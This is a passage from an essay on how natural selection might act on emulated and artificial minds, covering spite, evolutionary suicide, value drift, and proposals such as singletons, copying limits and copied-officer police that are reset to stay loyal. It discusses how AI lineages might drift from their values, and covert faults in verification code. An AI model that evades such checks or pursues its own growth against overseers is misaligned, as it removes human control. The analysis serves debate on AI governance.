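A destructive act can spread even if it harms the one who commits it. Biologists call such behaviour spite. Hamilton realised in 1970 that his rule about kin selection could explain it, since harming a competitor who is less likely than average to carry one's genes helps those genes relative to others. In some strains of *E. coli*, a few cells burst and die to release a poison called colicin. It kills other strains nearby but not the dead cells' relatives, which are immune.

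Selection favours lineages whose share of the total grows, so harming a rival at a loss to oneself works best when there are few competitors. Suppose several lineages have 100 units of wealth each, and one gives up 10 to destroy 50 of a rival's. If there are only two lineages, the attacker's share of the remaining wealth rises from 50% to about 64%, but if there are ten, it falls from 10% to about 9.6%.

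| Number of lineages | Attacker's share before | Attacker's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 25% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |

With more than six lineages, the attacker loses share because bystanders get most of the benefit. A market with thousands of independent lineages would therefore discourage spite, while a world divided between two powers would reward it. This counts against the hope raised by Patell's model that two states could preserve their citizens' welfare. With only one opponent, retaliation is more effective, but a successful surprise attack is also more valuable.

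Whether selection favours killing competitors also depends on location. Lin Chao and Bruce Levin found in 1981 that in well-stirred liquid, bacteria that made a poison called colicin gained on a sensitive strain only if they made up about 2% of the population or more. In a soft gel, where each colony stayed in one place, they gained even when they were extremely rare, because the poison cleared space around a colony that its own members then used. A spiteful lineage of emulations might similarly do best where it could seize its victims' hardware before anyone else did.

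### Evolutionary suicide

Destructive behaviour limits itself when its benefits shrink as it spreads. Hawks do worse as they meet more Hawks, and Tierra's parasites declined when they ran short of hosts. But the damage can also come all at once, as in evolutionary suicide, where selection within a population favours a trait that drives the whole population extinct.

Suppose a million emulations share a power station and each is supposed to pay for its maintenance. Those who don't pay can make 5% more copies per round than those who do. The station works perfectly until half the population has stopped paying, then fails, and everyone dies. If 1% refuse to pay at first, they reach half after about 94 rounds. Refusing increases a lineage's share in every round until then, because the replicator equation includes only current growth rates, not the effects of a future failure.

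Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen proved in 2001 that in a broad class of models, gradual evolution can drive a population to extinction only if the population collapses suddenly. If it shrank smoothly towards zero, cheats would eventually have so few others to exploit that cheating would stop being an advantage. The danger is therefore greatest for shared systems that show little sign of strain before they fail.

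Selection can favour bacteria that spread at the expense of their whole population. When food runs out, cells of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into mounds, and some of them become tough spores. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed normal cells with cheats that made few spores on their own but more than their fair share in mixed groups. Some cheats multiplied until too few cells could make spores and the population crashed, in some cases to extinction.

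Selection between groups can counteract such traits if there are many groups. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria and a virus that kills them in separate wells on laboratory plates. When they moved samples only between neighbouring wells, restrained viruses did better, because greedy ones killed off their hosts and died out locally. When samples could move anywhere, greedy viruses outcompeted restrained ones because they kept reaching fresh hosts before their local hosts ran out.

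Isolated colonies around different stars would be a little like the wells with only local movement. If 30 of 100 colonies adopted a fatal custom and died out, the other 70 could resettle those stars, and the custom would become rarer. But as with cultures on Earth, this fails if the custom spreads faster than it kills, and a popular idea sent by radio could reach a neighbouring star in a few years.

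Selection between groups works when surviving groups replace those that died out, so it cannot remove a trait that destroys the only population. Emulations on one planet might be a single population if they all relied on the same power, software and markets, even if they belonged to many lineages and countries. A custom that destroyed all of them would leave no other, more careful population to take their place. Surviving for a thousand rounds wouldn't prove that they had avoided such customs, since in the power station example everything works until the last round.

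Distance might not be enough to protect colonies from each other. Physicists have speculated that empty space could be unstable and that a violent enough event might trigger a collapse, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who favoured defence dominance puts the chance that someone could cause this at about 40%, based on what well-informed people have said. If it is possible, a single reckless colony could destroy all the others within reach, however good their defences.

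## Can selection be stopped or steered, and at what cost?

A law against experiments that might destroy space itself would work only if every colony obeyed it, including those that hoped to gain by breaking it. Rules against wasteful races or hidden copies would face the same difficulty. Some writers think powerful minds will fix their values early and protect them from competition, which would leave selection with little to change. Others expect selection to continue unless somebody takes control of it, and they disagree about whether control would be worse than letting it continue.

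### Will competition keep changing values?

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* calls the two usual pictures of the future "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". In the first, a single AI improves itself until nothing can rival it, and its values decide what happens. In the second, many AIs compete. But many competing minds could also have fixed values, if each could pass its own on to its successors unchanged. Christiano's hopeful argument depends on values being preserved like this, because an altruist who competes now and helps people later must stay altruistic in between.

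Software minds might keep their values stable better than people do. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An artificial mind need not die, and exact copying and resets could keep its values from drifting.

Exact copying won't be enough to preserve a lineage's values if its minds also redesign themselves. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that a world of emulations would be unstable because emulated researchers could invent new kinds of AI faster than human researchers can. Unless research stopped, a lineage would have to preserve its values through a series of unfamiliar designs.

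One writer has argued online that this may prove too hard, and puts the chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. The reason, which Carlsmith also gave, is that lineages that tolerate drift save the resources needed to prevent it. But such lineages soon have few descendants like themselves, so selection should favour some care about values, though not the maximum.

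Suppose 3% of each generation of copies acquire different values if nobody checks them. Light checks reduce this to 0.5% but slow the lineage's growth by 1%. Thorough checks prevent all drift but slow growth by 3%. Compared with the total growth of an unchecked lineage, the number of copies with the founder's values multiplies each generation by

- 0.97 with no checks,
- 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985 with light checks,
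- 0.97 with thorough checks.

The lineage with light checks wins, but after 100 generations only 61% of it would still have the founder's values. The same writer suggests that the best amount of checking would be lowest near a frontier, where those who move fast can claim more resources and new designs are hardest to check.

This wouldn't necessarily destroy everything we value. Fanatics would also struggle to keep their goals fixed, and humans still have traits inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. The writer still guesses that a future controlled by whatever minds competition produced would be only about a tenth as good as one controlled by humans.

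### Three ways out

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed than foragers and had more diseases, but their land produced more food per acre, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

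An evolutionary future need not be bad. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi explains that by choosing a future he means choosing it beforehand, since minds produced by competition will probably approve of the result.

Recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks nuclear power is generally safer and would make those countries more competitive. He suggests that they can afford such choices because people are far richer than subsistence requires. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to select the institutions best suited to it. Both conditions could end if progress slowed, and Assadi expects it to slow eventually, because under fixed laws of nature there is probably a best way to do most things.

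He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition always wins when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% must accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. For the product to be 1%, the three would have to average about 22%. Assadi doesn't offer his own estimates. The formula gives a minimum because a world government might exist and do nothing about selection. It applies only if humanity survives and keeps control of AI.

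A world government could ban practices that give competitors an advantage but that nobody wants. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled everyone. A world government might form if countries gave up power voluntarily, or if one conquered the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95%. If that country's output grew as much relative to the rest of the world's as Britain's did, its share would reach about 76%, which might still be enough to conquer the rest. The government would also have to last, since even a million years is a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

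Groups can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder because they can't easily bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and it accepts 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. It can then use its extra strength to demand the rest. Assadi mentions possible remedies, such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or robots that both sides build to enforce one. But rivals might distrust a machine they built together. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking code that verified nuclear warheads but secretly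 accepted fakes, and the winning program could pass objects containing very little nuclear material.

Strong defences would make agreement unnecessary. Before farmers had ships that could cross oceans, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could live as they liked. Distances between galaxies might eventually protect people in the same way, but those people would first have to compete hard enough to reach a safe place.

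### Changing what is fit

Bostrom proposes changing the environment so that minds with good lives are also the ones that multiply, if competition would otherwise remove consciousness and enjoyment. He argues that this would not mean helping the weak, because a society's rules partly determine who is strong.

The crudest method would be to ban minds from outsourcing functions to unconscious modules, but a ban would also prevent the modules' most valuable uses. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds. In the earlier example, Ada saved $300 a year on each function she hired out. A tax of $350 per function would lead her to keep all ten, but she would still gain by hiring a module that saved $800.

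He also suggests limiting what unconscious systems can own, protecting property rights, and banning the creation of psychopathic minds or minds hostile to humans. He wouldn't try to eliminate every joyless competitor, because robots without feelings might leave conscious minds with a smaller share of the world's wealth but more in total.

People who value conscious minds could pay for them without any government policy, but Bostrom doubts that they would pay enough. A million people might want happy minds to exist in the distant future, yet each might contribute nothing because one contribution makes no noticeable difference. Their values might also change. Powerful unconscious systems might rob conscious minds, influence governments to pass unfair laws, or take unclaimed parts of space.

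A country that adopted Bostrom's taxes would be less productive than a rival without them. Selection would then act between countries, and the country with the taxes would become less important or have to repeal them, which it might do in advance if it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone.

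A country with strong defences may be an exception, since it could keep its taxes and survive without ruling anybody else. Bostrom would still consider it a disaster if faster-growing rivals took almost all the remaining resources.

A singleton that settled other stars would also have to keep its colonies loyal. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and checking each generation of colonies more strictly than the last, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. That chance would have to fall quickly. If each new colony in a chain has a 1% chance of defecting, only 37% of chains reach 100 colonies without a defection. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with each new colony, 98% of chains never have a defection. But if it falls from 1% to 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, then 1/4 of 1% and so on, it still approaches zero, yet every chain will almost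 certainly have a defection eventually.

Even a perfectly loyal singleton would contain officials and departments competing for promotion and money. Selection among them could gradually change how the singleton used its power.

### What good founders would achieve

A less ambitious measure is to choose the first emulations carefully. Shulman hopes that selection, testing and cultivation could make them benevolent, and that they would then form a singleton before competition had changed them much. A short head start might give them a long time to prepare. In Salamon's example, a country develops emulations four years before its rivals and runs them a thousand times faster than humans, which gives them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

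Founders could also protect themselves against drift in their values. Bostrom suggests that an emulation who wants to alter her own mind could first make a copy with the authority to reverse the change. The copy would judge the result by the values she had before.

The founders wouldn't all need to be benevolent if the benevolent ones could restrain the others. Millidge's observation that several weaker minds can unite against a stronger one gives some reason for hope, since a well-disposed majority would also begin with most of the power. But a majority that did nothing with its power wouldn't last. Suppose founders with good values make up 99% of the population, and a rival type multiplies 1% faster per generation. By the replicator equation, the rivals reach half the population after

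ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462 generations

or about nine years at one generation a week.

| Founders' starting share | Rival's advantage per generation | Generations until rivals reach half | Time at one generation a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 462 | 9 years |
| 99.99% | 1% | 926 | 18 years |
| 99% | 0.1% | 4,597 | 88 years |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 9,215 | 177 years |

Starting with a hundredth as many rivals only doubles the time they take to become the majority, whereas reducing their advantage to a tenth makes it about ten times as long. Testing founders more strictly therefore achieves less than removing whatever makes good values a handicap. If a handicap remains, the founders must keep enforcing rules against the rivals for as long as they want to stay in the majority.

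The founders might need only a little enforcement. They could cancel a 1% advantage by finding and stopping just under 1% of the rivals' copies in each generation. If policing slowed their own growth by 0.5%, they would have to stop about 1.5%.

But founders who left the policing to others would avoid this loss and grow faster. If half of them did so, the share still policing would fall from 50% to 1% in about 18 years, at one generation a week. A tax on everyone could remove the advantage of shirking, though somebody would need enough power to collect it. Good founders would therefore gain time to build an enforcement system, but they would still need one.

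### Limits on copying

Copying drives selection, so a limit on copying can affect it, but the effect depends on who gets the permits. A law that allows only a million emulations could keep wages well above subsistence, but if lineages can buy permits from one another, Ben still earns more than Ada and can gradually outbid her. If every lineage has the same number of permits and can't sell them, no lineage can outnumber another.

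Under equal permits, clients would wait longer for contracts because Ben could not replace slower lawyers, and many people who would have had good lives would never exist. The permits would stop only one kind of selection, since Ben could still grow richer than Ada and harmful creeds could still spread by persuasion.

Hanson's warning about hidden copies applies to either scheme, because the more a permit is worth, the more a lineage gains by copying without one. Countries without limits would also have an advantage. If an unrestricted emulation economy doubled every three weeks and a restricted one every four, the first would be about 20 times as large after a year if both started at the same size. The restricted country would then have to abandon its limits, rely on its defences, or persuade its rival to adopt the same rules.

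### Police who never change sides

Superorganisms, whose members will die for their group's shared aims, could make such rules much easier to enforce. Shulman points out that copies of one saved state could staff an entire police force, with the usual tests and resets to keep the officers loyal. There might be one officer for every other resident, which would make it much harder to hide copies or weapons.

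Superorganisms could also check that other countries kept their promises. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other and want to restrict a dangerous technology. Joint inspection teams would include copies from each country's ruling lineage. Every inspector could independently alert the world to a violation, but only through short public messages that left no room for codes. The countries would regularly reset the inspectors to saved versions so that they couldn't pass on military secrets they had seen.

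The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. This would help, but the warhead contest shows that readers can miss a deliberate fault. The states might also disagree about which saved copies of the inspectors were safe to use.

A government could use the same police to enforce a liberal constitution or, as Shulman acknowledges, to create a permanent totalitarian state. Human dictators depend on soldiers and clerks who may change their minds, and some have fallen because troops refused to fire on crowds. A copied officer who refused an order could be reset to erase any memory of refusing, so resets would prevent second thoughts as effectively as they prevent corruption. Shulman's method would therefore make the choice of founders far more important, because the police might keep enforcing the founders' mistakes for ever.

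### The case against control

Carlsmith thinks some forms of competition may have to be prevented, but he wants people to face how frightening this would be. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A government that stops anyone else from becoming powerful may suppress better successors. It might also be incompetent, impose one culture on everybody, or keep out newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. Supporters of control usually picture their favourite version but may get a different one.

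Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because avoiding all change is easier than identifying the changes that threaten a regime.

Hanson would rather let competition continue. He thinks large systems tend to decay or destroy themselves, and that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy. A world government would have no rival to replace it if it decayed. It might also forbid people from settling distant stars because it couldn't control them there.

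He also accepts that his descendants' values will change, as his ancestors' did. For example, they might communicate so much by text that most lose interest in music. He doesn't think such a change would be terrible enough to justify handing all power to one ruler. He argues that competition has not destroyed all value, since brains have existed for at least half a billion years and the lives of creatures with brains seem on average to have been worth living.

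That judgement about animals' lives is disputable, and even a good record might not continue once people could copy minds. Hanson also predicts that our descendants will eventually want reproduction for its own sake, after which competition need not change their values again. If they wanted nothing else, they would be very close to Carlsmith's locusts. So a person can share Hanson's tolerance of change and still object to where he expects it to lead.

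Bostrom responds to the fear of stagnation by arguing that a singleton could allow experiments and intervene only when one turned dangerous. But he admits that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi thinks encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. He also doubts how much deliberate efforts can achieve, because the more strongly competition determines history, the less anyone's decisions matter.

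Suppose an effort to create a world government would reduce the chance of a ruinous evolutionary future from 40% to 35%, but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 4%. The effort would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small errors in them could reverse the answer.

Narrower controls would carry less risk. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require restraints on at least locust-like values, and most people would lose little from such a ban. But if locusts emerge gradually from ordinary minds that care slightly too much about growth, someone would have to decide where to set the limit and inspect many minds to find which ones exceed it.

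Waiting until the risks are clearer could also be a mistake. Hendrycks argues that people can still escape the logic of natural selection now that they understand it, but less and less will depend on them as machines take over their work. Assadi adds that competition may change what the dominant minds want before anyone can stop it. Whoever could eventually choose the future might then choose one that hardly anyone alive today would want.
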